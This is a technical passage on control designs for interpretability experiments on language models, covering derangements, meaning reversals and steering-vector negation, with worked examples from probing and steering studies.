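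Like the balanced permutations described earlier, derangements don't form a group, because applying one after another doesn't always give a derangement. For example, swapping two items twice puts both back in place. Hemerik and Goeman warn that a permutation test without a group can produce far too many or far too few false positives. They cite a 2009 paper by Southworth, Kim and Owen that made this point about balanced permutations.

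Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, show that a test at threshold α using balanced permutations of n items has a false positive rate of at most about 2α, plus a term that they expect to shrink like 1/n. Restricted sets in general have no such limit. In one of their examples, data with no effect get the smallest possible p-value, 1/n, at least 18 percent of the time when n is large. In those cases, every allowed change swaps two items, and every swap reverses the sign of the test statistic.

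They also propose applying two restricted permutations in succession as a repair. The false positive rate is then at most 2α if the set contains the inverse of each of its permutations. Derangements meet this condition, but two random derangements in succession leave n/(n − 1) items in place on average, slightly more than an ordinary shuffle does. The repair therefore brings back the accidental correct pairs that the derangement was meant to exclude.

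The error is usually small for a correlation over many items. The negative bias lowers the whole null distribution by 1/√(n − 1) standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, this raises a 5 percent false positive rate to about 6 percent with 100 items and about 10 percent with eight.

Cyclic shifts avoid the problem. The researcher puts the items in an order chosen without looking at the results, then moves every partner along by 1, 2, and so on up to n − 1 places. Each shift is a derangement, and together with the original arrangement they form a group. Comparing the real pairing with all n arrangements therefore gives an exact test if every pairing would be equally likely without an effect. The smallest possible p-value is 1/n, so this works with 100 items but not with eight, where p can't fall below 0.125. For smaller sets, it is better to take the p-value from ordinary permutations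 and use derangements only to measure how well wrong partners do.

### The procedure

1. State which pairing the claim is about and what counts as a correct partner.
2. Sort the items into bins by nuisance variables such as prompt length.
3. Draw a derangement within each bin.
4. Count the items whose new partner belongs to the same category as the old one or is a copy of it.
5. If the partners are vectors, compute the retained alignment of each one, which is its cosine with the vector it replaces.
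6. Rescale the new vectors to match the size of the original intervention, run the test and record the effect with its sign.
7. Repeat with other derangements, and compute the p-value from ordinary permutations within the bins or from cyclic shifts.

Step 2 prevents partners from failing for irrelevant reasons. For example, a vector from a 200-token prompt might work badly in a 10-token prompt only because the lengths differ.

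For step 3, the researcher can shuffle a bin repeatedly until no item stays in its original place, which takes about 2.7 attempts on average in all but the smallest bins. Each bin has to be handled separately, because shuffling 20 bins at once until all of them are deranged would take about 500 million attempts.

Smaller bins match the items more closely but increase the negative bias, which depends on the size of the bin, not the dataset. Two items in a bin can only swap partners, and a bin of one can't be deranged. Deranging within bins also preserves any differences between bins. If a share B of the variation in the values lies between bins and a share W lies within them, bins of b items give an expected correlation of B − W/(b − 1). With B = W = 0.5 and bins of four, this is 0.33, so the correlation can stay clearly positive even though every item has a new partner.

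### Items that move within their category

An item's new partner may be equivalent to its old one. If c of the b items in a bin belong to the same category, each of those c items gets a partner from that category with probability (c − 1)/(b − 1).

Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*. In each run, six AI agents answered questions together. Two received useful evidence, and the other four received irrelevant passages. Each agent kept records of how helpful each of the six, including itself, had been when consulted. For the control, Chu and colleagues left each agent's record of itself in place and deranged the other five records.

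Over 12 runs, the agents had 144 records about evidence holders. After the derangement, 47 (32.6 percent) were still attached to an evidence holder. Of these, 24 were the agents' records of themselves, which the design kept in place. The other 23 had moved from one evidence holder to the other.

The 23 records are close to the expected number, which is about 24. Each agent with an irrelevant passage has two records about evidence holders. Each of these records moves to one of four other agents, one of whom is the other evidence holder, so it stays in the same role with probability 1/4. There are 96 such records, two for each of four agents in each of 12 runs. An evidence holder has only one record about another evidence holder, and it never stays in the same role because the other four agents all lack evidence.

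The total of 32.6 percent is also close to the one third expected from a free shuffle of all six records, so the derangement disrupted the agents' roles no more than random assignment would have. The disruption was uneven because evidence holders kept accurate records of themselves. Chu and colleagues treat the control as a partial disruption. Agents using Qwen3-32B chose whom to consult better with the correct records than with the deranged ones, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. For Gemma-4-31B, the interval included zero.

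They suggest a stricter follow-up that would clear agents' records of themselves, move every record about an evidence holder to an agent without evidence, and give both evidence holders the record of an agent without it. This would remove the overlap, but it would also mislead agents by giving them poor records of the peers they should consult. The difference between results with correct and reversed records would then include both the benefit of good memory and the harm of bad memory. Adding a comparison with empty records, which Chu and colleagues already use in another condition, would separate the two.

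For a concept with two poles, no derangement can both change every label and leave the labels uninformative. Suppose true and false statements are equally common. Giving every statement a partner from the other class reverses all the labels, so they still distinguish the two classes. If partners may come from the same class, nearly half of the statements keep their label.

Duplicates cause the same problem but are harder to notice. Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, tested a language model on the openings of 400 computer programs, but only 298 of the texts were distinct, and 41 programs shared the same opening. A derangement of such openings could give a program another program's opening that is identical to its own.

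### What the wrong partner retains

Vectors from different prompts may resemble each other even if no category links them. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length s and an individual part of length r, and all these parts are perpendicular. The cosine between any two vectors is then s²/(s² + r²), which is 0.5 when s = r. A derangement keeps the shared part, so the control will reproduce some of the effect if that part contributes to it.

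Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured this overlap in a study of model merging, in which a researcher adds the weight changes from two fine-tuned models, A and B, to one base model. For each prompt, Zhu computed

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0,

where h_AB is the hidden state in the merged model, h_A and h_B are the states with only one of the changes, and h_0 is the state in the base model. The vector I is the part of the merged state that the separate changes don't add up to. Subtracting it from the merged state reduced a measure of interference in the model's output.

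To test whether the vector had to come from the same prompt, Zhu sorted the prompts into bins by length and drew a derangement within each bin, so that every prompt received another prompt's vector, rescaled to the norm of its original one. A separate "wrong-pair" control kept the prompt but built the vector with a different second task. The table shows the average reduction in interference over three training runs, five layers and three merging strengths. Negative values mean interference increased.

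| Vector | Cosine with the correct vector | Reduction in interference |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own | 1 | 0.025 |
| Another prompt's, from the derangement | Near 0 | −0.012 |
| Random direction | Near 0 | −0.006 |
| Wrong task pair | About 0.25 | −0.029 |

The derangement was a clean control here because the vectors taken from other prompts had almost no overlap with the correct ones. The mismatched vectors increased interference, so the benefit depended on using each prompt's own vector.

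The wrong-pair control shows why the cosine should be reported. At one layer, its vector had a cosine of 0.25 with the correct one and reduced interference by 0.007, a quarter of the correct vector's 0.028. That result fits an effect proportional to retained alignment. Over all five layers, however, the same control increased interference more than the vectors with no overlap did, so the rest of the vector must also have mattered. Zhu claims only that the effect is specific to the direction of I, and not to the pair of tasks.

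Zhu fixed one derangement in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable one. The study's confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with other derangements. The benefit was limited to the output measure, and removing I did not restore lost skills in merged models.

### Training on the wrong partners

A researcher can also apply a derangement before training, so that the model cannot learn the correct pairing. At test time, a wrong partner should lower the performance of a model that uses the pairing, but a model trained only on wrong partners should respond the same way to right and wrong ones.

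Xiao used both kinds of derangement on a language model that completes programs for computer-aided design. Each program began with a header that listed features of the finished part, such as "circle" or "thin". Xiao measured the share of the intended features that appeared in the part, counting programs that failed to run as zero. A model trained with correct headers scored 0.325 when it received another program's header as text, lower than the 0.406 scored by a model trained without headers.

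This model may have followed the wrong header, or it may have performed badly on any unfamiliar combination of header and program. Xiao therefore trained a control model on the same programs and headers, but gave every program another program's header. This kept each header as common as before and removed only its link to the program.

Even so, between 8.8 and 9.7 percent of the deranged headers were correct by chance, because many programs share the same features. If a share f of the programs has a given header, a program with that header gets an identical one with probability close to f. The expected match rate is therefore about Σf², summed over the distinct headers, and the observed rate is what eleven equally common headers would produce. The control model could learn a little about the true link from these matches, which would make it more sensitive to wrong headers and the comparison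 more conservative.

Among programs that ran, replacing correct headers with wrong ones lowered the control model's score by only 0.007, compared with 0.326 for the standard model. Xiao treats these figures as descriptive because the header also affects which programs run. When failed programs counted as zero, the standard model's drop was still 0.180 larger than the control's (95 percent confidence interval 0.146 to 0.213).

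The standard model's sensitivity therefore depends on having learned which headers go with which programs. But that sensitivity could come from either following the header or detecting the mismatch, and the control model, for which mismatches were normal, would do neither. Other evidence suggests that the standard model did follow the header, at least in part. When a wrong header named a feature that the true design lacked, the model produced that feature far more often than when the header didn't name it. This was true of three of the four features that Xiao scored.

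The control model was below the model trained without headers, by 0.063 with correct headers and 0.066 with wrong ones. Training on deranged headers had made it slightly worse whichever header it received. The control therefore can't explain why wrong headers pushed the standard model below the same baseline, and Xiao draws conclusions only from the change between correct and wrong headers.

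## Reversing what the question or the answer means

If every true statement in a dataset is followed by "Yes", no shuffle or derangement can separate truth from the answer word, but reversing the meaning of the question or answer can. The researcher keeps each statement the same and either negates the question or tells the model to answer "No" for correct and "Yes" for incorrect. A direction that tracks truth should still rank the statements in the same order, while one that tracks the answer word should reverse that order.

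### The procedure

1. Fit the direction under ordinary wording, such as "Is this correct? Answer Yes or No."
2. Freeze the direction, its sign and any scaling of the hidden states.
3. Write reversed prompts that change only the question or the meaning of the answers.
4. Write a neutral prompt that changes the answer symbols without reversing anything, for example from "Yes" and "No" to "A" and "B".
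5. Score the hidden states from every prompt with the frozen direction. Keep each statement's original label and don't choose a new orientation.
6. Fit a new direction on the reversed prompts and score it on held-out statements.
7. Check how often the model itself follows the reversed instruction.

As in a label shuffle, all versions of a statement should be in the same set, either training or test. Choosing a new orientation in step 5 would hide an inversion.

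Some researchers count an item as passed only if both of its versions are classified correctly. Chance for this score isn't always 25 percent. When both versions have the same correct answer, a direction that has no information about truth but scores them alike gets both right half the time. Sion (2026) found the same problem in *Before the Choice* with pairs where the correct answer changes, because opposite guesses can get both right 50 percent of the time, and switched to accuracy on single items.

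### Kept, lost and inverted rankings in the toy dataset

In the toy dataset, asking "Is this false?" changes a true statement's state from (1, g) to (1, −g), where g is the strength of the answer word. The state's score on the ordinary direction (2, 2g) changes from 2 + 2g² to 2 − 2g². False statements have the negatives of these scores.

| g | Score of a true statement, ordinary | Score of a true statement, reversed | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, reversed |
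|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | −6 | 1 | 0 |

The reversal keeps the ranking at g = 0.5, removes it at g = 1 and inverts it at g = 2. At g = 1 the AUROC is 0.5 because the truth part of the score and the word part cancel. The hidden states still contain the information about truth, since the first coordinate separates the statements perfectly.

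At g = 0.5 the direction passes even though a fifth of its squared length lies along the answer word. Passing therefore shows that the truth part is larger than the answer-word part, but the direction may still be impure. The impurity is visible in the score's fall from 2.5 to 1.5, so it helps to report the gap in scores as well as the AUROC.

A new direction fitted on the reversed prompts, as in step 6, is (2, −2g), and its AUROC is 1 for every g. The AUROC would also be 1 if the hidden states contained only the answer word, because "No" now identifies true statements as well as "Yes" did before. A low AUROC in step 6 suggests that the information is gone or no longer linear, but a high one doesn't prove that the information is about truth. A single direction that works under both wordings is better evidence of that. Fitting on both wordings together produces such a direction here, since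 the average of (2, 2g) and (2, −2g) is (2, 0), which lies along the truth axis.

### Splitting a score into concept and response

Real scores overlap, so it is useful to measure how far apart the two groups are. The separation is the average score of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, divided by the standard deviation within a group. Suppose that the concept contributes c to it and the response contributes r, and that a meaning reversal changes only the sign of r:

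- ordinary wording: c + r
- reversed wording: c − r

If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single score. The chance that this difference is positive is therefore

AUROC = Φ(separation/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.815 under ordinary wording corresponds to a separation of 1.27, and one of 0.650 under a negated question to 0.54. Half their sum gives c ≈ 0.91, and half their difference gives r ≈ 0.36. The ranking inverts when r exceeds c.

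The split depends on c staying the same. A negated question may be harder, which may weaken the concept in the hidden states. With r = 0, a fall in c from 1.27 to 0.54 would produce the same two AUROCs. But weakening alone can't push the AUROC below 0.5, so a clear inversion requires some component that changes sign.

The same arithmetic works for a model's answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* asks models whether using a tool is wise in a given situation, and then asks reversed versions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model may say "No" to the first question because it requires strong evidence before acting or because it prefers the word "No". After recoding, the measured threshold is the evidence threshold plus the word preference in the ordinary version, and the evidence threshold minus the word preference in the reversed version. The preference for "No" explained nearly all of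 the apparent caution in four of the 16 models, while the other 12 remained cautious without it.

### A correctness direction under reversed instructions

The AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.650 come from *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, by Jang, Lee and colleagues at KAIST (2026). They had four language models answer questions from four datasets on mathematics, general knowledge, science and trivia. Each model then saw its own answer again and judged whether it was correct. The researchers took the hidden states from the last layer, just before the model gave its verdict, and standardised them. The direction was the difference between the mean states for correct and incorrect answers. They kept all versions of a question in the same fold.

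The main results are averages over 14 combinations of model and dataset and five phrasings of each instruction. "Verdict" is the AUROC of the model's own preference between the two possible answers, scored by their meaning. The last column shows results for a new direction fitted under the same instruction.

| Instruction | Verdict | Frozen direction | New direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes means correct | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
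| A means correct, B incorrect | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.804 |
| B means correct, A incorrect | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| 0 means correct, 1 incorrect | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| False means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.803 |
| No means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.805 |

The larger falls occurred when a negative word had to express a positive judgement or when the question was negative. Switching to letters barely affected the frozen direction, so a new prompt format alone doesn't explain these falls.

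The direction did worse on two other tasks. With the question negated, its AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.504 for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and from 0.903 to 0.480 for safety (whether a response is safe). Under the equal-variance model, these figures give c ≈ 0.79 and r ≈ 0.78 for entailment, and c ≈ 0.88 and r ≈ 0.95 for safety. In both cases the two parts nearly cancel, as in the toy case with g = 1.

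Among the 14 correctness combinations, the AUROC under the negated question ranged from 0.174 to 0.944. Three were below 0.5, and an average can hide such inversions. The table compares four of the 14 combinations.

| Model and dataset | Direction, ordinary | Direction, negated | Verdict, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trivia | 0.859 | 0.174 | 0.853 |
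| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.351 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 0.840 | 0.684 | 0.432 |

The last two rows show why step 7 is necessary. A verdict AUROC below 0.5 means the model tended to say "Yes" to correct answers even when asked whether they were incorrect. The answer word was therefore still correlated with correctness much as usual, so a direction that tracked the word could pass the test. In the second row, the model followed the negated question and the direction inverted. Across the 14 combinations, the drop in the direction's performance had a rank correlation of 0.62 with how often the model gave the right word under the negated question. Only the first row is a convincing pass, because the model followed the instruction and the direction still worked.

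The results also depend on the choice of probe. When the question was negated, a logistic probe tuned on ordinary wording fell from 0.824 to 0.732, a smaller drop than for the difference in means, but it dropped more than the difference in means when the answers changed to letters.

### Removing the expression subspace

Although the frozen direction fails, the hidden states may still contain a judgement of correctness. To find out, Jang and colleagues estimated what they call the expression subspace, a small set of directions along which a hidden state changes when the instruction changes but the judged content doesn't.

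They took the same input under two instructions and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They centred these differences and used a singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to find the directions along which they varied most. Finally, they removed the part of the correctness direction w that lay in this subspace:

w′ = w − EEᵀw,

where the columns of E are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

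In the toy dataset, changing the question shifts a true statement's state by (0, 2g) and a false one's by (0, −2g), so the differences all lie on the second axis. Removing the component along that axis from (2, 2g) leaves (2, 0), which lies on the truth axis. The method needs no truth labels because differences with opposite signs still lie on the same line.

Removing the average change between instructions wouldn't work on the toy data. The true and false statements change in opposite directions, so the average state is (0, 0) under both questions and there is nothing to subtract. This may explain why two standard methods for erasing information about which instruction the model received didn't help on the real data. Under the negated question, the median AUROC was 0.694 before erasure, and 0.695 and 0.689 after erasure with the two methods.

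The expression subspace typically had eight dimensions out of several thousand, but it contained about half of the correctness direction's squared length. The table shows the AUROC before and after removal.

| Task and reversal | Original direction | After removal | New direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, No means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
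| Correctness, False means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Entailment, negated question | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

Under ordinary wording, removing the subspace changed the AUROC for correctness only from 0.815 to 0.818. The subspace was estimated without the tested reversals, using examples of negation from entailment and safety for the correctness task, and from correctness for the other two tasks. The recovery therefore shows that negation affects the hidden states in a similar way across different judgements.

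For the Qwen2.5-14B trivia result, the equal-variance model gives c ≈ 0.10 and r ≈ 1.42. These values describe one particular direction, so they do not show that the model barely represented correctness under the negated question. Removing the subspace raised the AUROC from 0.174 to 0.829. The original direction's response part had also added noise that masked the concept.

Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect, and removing the main axes of variation in the hidden states worsened the result under the negated question. To check whether the subspace merely captured cases where the model changed its mind, Jang and colleagues estimated it again using only pairs in which the model's two verdicts expressed the same judgement. The median AUROC under the negated question was then 0.784, compared with 0.805 for the full method.

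In another test they fitted the direction to the model's own "Yes" and "No" verdicts instead of the true labels. Under the negated question, the direction's median AUROC for predicting the ordinary verdicts fell from 0.996 to 0.354, and removing the subspace raised it to 0.925. On items where the model's two verdicts contradicted each other, the corrected direction still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. The hidden states therefore still reflected the original judgement when the model gave a contradictory answer.

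The result held in Gemma-2-9B, which Jang and colleagues added after fixing the method and writing down their predictions. Its direction's score fell from 0.812 to 0.545 under the negated question and recovered to 0.798. Every judgement in the study had two possible answers, and the verdicts were single tokens or short sentences, so longer answers may need a different subspace.

### Where in the network the reversal takes effect

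Jang and colleagues repeated the test at five depths, fitting a new ordinary direction at each. The values of c and r below follow from their average AUROCs under the equal-variance model.

| Depth | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, negated | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.783 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
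| Last layer | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Halfway through the network, the direction for correctness hardly depends on the question's polarity. The response part appears later, as the model prepares its answer. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this change, because it is almost the same at 75 percent depth and at the last layer. A researcher who chose among the later layers by ordinary AUROC alone could easily pick one where the direction fails.

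Steering followed a similar pattern. At 75 percent depth, Jang and colleagues added the direction fitted under "Yes means correct" and measured the logit of the answer that meant "correct" minus the logit of the other answer. Per unit of steering, this difference rose by 2.39 with "Yes" and "No", by 1.30 when "A" meant correct and by 0.46 when "B" did. The average of the last two figures, 0.88, is the push towards "correct", and half their difference, 0.42, is a push towards the letter "A".

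Directions fitted to shuffled labels had average slopes between 0.001 and 0.005, so the effect depended on the labels. As in Raj's study, though, an average near zero could hide individual shuffled directions with opposite effects. At half depth, the slopes were 0.61 for "A means correct" and 0.49 for "B means correct", so the push towards "A" was only 0.06, half the difference between them.

At 90 percent depth, the slope was −0.16 when "B" meant correct, so adding the correctness direction made the model slightly more likely to answer "A", which meant incorrect. The shuffled labels did not reveal this inversion.

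### Truth directions and negated statements

This kind of failure first appeared in research on truth directions, with negated statements. Negating a statement, unlike negating a question about it, changes the label, because "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. There may also be no answer word. Negation usually reverses how an association between words relates to truth, since "Paris" and "France" go together in both sentences but only one sentence is true.

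In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks (probes) to recognise true statements from the hidden states of LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about other topics were right on 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts, but on 37 to 41 percent of negated facts. When they added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose to only 53 to 60 percent. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

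Marks and Tegmark suggested how such a feature could coexist with a real truth direction. A truth feature would correlate with the label in both affirmative and negated statements, while a feature such as close association would correlate positively in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. In LLaMA-2-13B's early layers, true and false city statements separated in opposite directions for the two groups. These directions became perpendicular in somewhat later layers and finally aligned. Training on both groups improved generalisation, as expected if the opposite correlations of the association feature partly cancel.

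However, training on opposites didn't always improve steering, even when it improved detection. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones, probes became more accurate on Spanish translations. But when they used the difference-in-means direction to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false translations as true, the effect fell from 0.71 to 0.26 of the full change.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wrote the two features into one equation. They approximated the hidden state of a statement as

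μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average state for its topic and polarity, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones.

Affirmative statements alone therefore give the direction t_G + t_P, and negated ones give t_G − t_P. These correspond to (1, g) and (1, −g) in the toy dataset. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between the two fitted directions is

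(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)/(‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²).

It is near −1 when the polarity-sensitive part dominates, 0 when the two parts are equal, and near 1 when the general truth part dominates. This reproduces the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw.

On topics left out of training, Bürger and colleagues found that the general truth direction, t_G, classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones. For some sentences, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", true and false versions separated only along t_G, so the polarity-sensitive part isn't present in every true-false contrast.

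Later work found that whether the claim holds depends on the layer. Bürger and colleagues had studied LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested every layer of the related Llama-3.1-8B. A probe fitted on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and the general one about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage.

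This is the opposite of the depth pattern in the KAIST study, where the direction passed in the middle of the network and failed near the end. The two studies read the hidden state at different points in the text, which could explain both patterns. Poulis and colleagues read it at the full stop of a negated statement, and early layers may not yet have combined "not" with the rest of the sentence. Jang and colleagues read it just before the model answered a question, where late layers prepare the answer word. Levinstein and Herrmann's results don't fit this explanation neatly, because their probes failed on negated statements in the last nine of 60 layers. They used an older model, non-linear probes and more varied statements, any of which could account for the difference.

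Two other studies give reasons not to expect a perfect reversal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, so a weak model may fail the test because it has no such direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. The two directions weren't exact opposites, and they were less opposed for the probes that generalised better. Truth and falsehood may therefore not lie on one line, in which case c + r and c − r are only an approximation.

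### Consistency scores for harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned polarity into a test of an unsupervised probe. They applied the method of Burns and colleagues to pairs of statements, one safe and one harmful, which gives four scores between 0 and 1:

- s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No"
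- h₊ and h₋ for the harmful statement with "Yes" and "No"

If the probe follows the content, accepting the safe statement should score like rejecting the harmful one, so s₊ ≈ h₋ and s₋ ≈ h₊. Polar Consistency measures the departure from this pattern:

PC = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] · sign(s₊ − h₊) · sign(h₋ − s₋).

The Contradiction Index measures agreement with both statements or with neither:

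CI = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋.

The first row below is an example from Sadiekh and colleagues. The others apply their formulas to invented scores.

| Pattern | s₊ | s₋ | h₊ | h₋ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts safe, rejects harmful | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts harmful, rejects safe | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Almost no preference | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
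| Follows the word "Yes" | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.624 | 0.82 |
| Follows "Yes", with two scores changed by 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 | −0.625 | 0.82 |

A Polar Consistency near zero can mean either a clear preference or almost no preference, and the Contradiction Index separates the two. Neither metric distinguishes the first two rows, which differ only in the probe's arbitrary sign. When the probe follows the answer word, as in the last two rows, Polar Consistency can be large and positive or large and negative, so its sign alone is poor evidence of inversion. The high Contradiction Index shows the problem in both of those rows.

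Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models and added a control that replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This lowered the scores of models whose hidden states had consistently separated harmful from safe statements, but not the scores of the others. The result rules out a probe that reacts to any extra word, but not one that reacts to "not" itself, since the control removes that word too. Such a probe could perfectly separate the statements in pairs where only the safe one contains "not". Their second kind of pair, in which the safe statement is an independent sentence, gives a better check.

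### When negation changes the task

A meaning reversal is a clean test only if the judged content and the model's judgement of it stay the same. In the KAIST study, the model's verdicts became worse under the negated question, so the question was harder to answer. Its judgement of the content seems to have stayed the same, because the direction at half depth was unaffected and the corrected direction worked at every depth. Most of the fall in AUROC therefore came from how the model expressed that judgement. The fall wouldn't support this conclusion without the additional measurements.

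A prompt with two reversals, such as "Is this false? Answer No if it is false and Yes if it is true", could help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the answer word. A true statement is again followed by "Yes", so its state in the toy dataset returns to (1, g), but the instruction is at least as complicated as a single reversal. If the answer word caused the original fall in AUROC, the AUROC should recover, provided the model follows the instruction. It should stay low if difficulty was the cause.

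Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, used a similar double change to study negation in inference. They gave their models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and had them classify the claim as true, false or unknown. If both sentences describe the same event, the answer depends on whether their polarities agree. Let p₁ and p₂ be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product p₁p₂ is +1 when the polarities agree and −1 when they differ. Negating one sentence reverses its sign, while negating both leaves it unchanged.

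Doan and colleagues looked for a separate subspace for each of these variables. They replaced the part of a hidden state inside the subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as the variable predicted. The table shows how often it did in the worst of several checks designed to exclude the other variables.

| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, before answer | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, before answer |
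|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3% | 41.7% | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0% | 52.4% | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Agreement between them | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Each sentence's polarity is easiest to identify soon after the model reads it, and the agreement between the two sentences remains identifiable until the model answers. A direction that inverts when one sentence is negated could represent either that sentence's polarity or the agreement. Negating both sentences distinguishes these cases, because only a direction for a single sentence's polarity still inverts.

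When the events match, agreement also determines whether the answer is "T" or "F". The subspace at the end of the claim can't represent the letter, because the model hasn't yet read which letters to use. The subspace just before the answer could, and swapping the meanings of "T" and "F" would test whether it does.

Doan and colleagues learned the agreement subspace from sentences with "did not", and it also worked for other forms of negation, including "failed to". It didn't transfer reliably between prompts with matching and non-matching events. When the replacement came from a prompt whose events didn't match but whose polarities had the same relation, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5 percent of cases. If John visited one place and the claim concerns another, the polarities have no bearing on the answer, and the model may not represent their agreement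 in the same way. A frozen direction can fail on such prompts because negation has a different role in them.

The correct prediction can also depend on what the direction is meant to represent. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before a related statement and called the premise either "correct" or "incorrect". One prompt described a picture of children playing in water and then claimed the children were wet. If the model treats the label as true, calling the premise "incorrect" should remove or reverse its support for the claim. If the model judges the premise for itself, the label should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues scored departures from both expectations, and a probe that responds to the premise can't satisfy both. A researcher testing a belief direction would have to choose one expectation before running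 the reversal, because an unchanged score would count as a success only under the second.

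## Reversing the vector or the situation in steering tests

In a steering test, researchers can subtract the vector instead of adding it (vector negation) or change the situation so that the opposite response is correct (a mirrored situation).

The table applies both checks to the earlier example of a vector meant to make a model truthful. The score measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer after the user makes a factual claim. Each row shows how a different kind of vector would change that score.

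| Effect of adding the vector | Add, user wrong | Subtract, user wrong | Add, user right | Subtract, user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More truthful | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| More opposed to the user | Up | Down | Down | Up |
| General damage | Down | Down | Down | Down |

If the user is always wrong, truthfulness and opposition to the user predict the same results, even when the vector is negated. Only cases where the user is right can distinguish them.

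### Why most vectors pass negation

If a researcher adds c times a direction to the hidden state, the change in the behaviour score is approximately

E(c) = ac + bc²,

where a is the slope of the score along the direction and b describes its curvature. Subtracting the same amount gives E(−c) = −ac + bc². For small c the squared term hardly matters, so the effect reverses for any vector with a nonzero slope, whatever the vector represents.

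*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly approximates a model's next-token scores as changing linearly with an added vector. The effect then depends on which tokens' scores the vector itself raises, and subtracting the vector should make those tokens less likely. Even the backwards vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* have the opposite effect when subtracted, promoting their concept.

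Half the difference between the two measurements, [E(c) − E(−c)]/2, is the part of the effect that reverses with the sign of the vector, and half their sum, [E(c) + E(−c)]/2, is the part common to both signs. In the main sycophancy audit by Luo and colleagues, adding the vector changed the score by +4.232 and subtracting it changed the score by −3.898. The reversing part is 4.065 and the common part is only 0.167, which rules out general damage as the main cause.

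Random directions in the same audit had a much larger common part. Their reversing parts cancel in the average, so their mean effect of +1.12 estimates the average common part. If they all had this common part and their effects were roughly normally distributed, only about one in eight would have changed sign when negated. At this strength, negation distinguished the sycophancy vector from most random ones. But a vector for opposing the user, or for answering "No", could also have a steep slope and pass the test just as easily.

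### When subtraction fails

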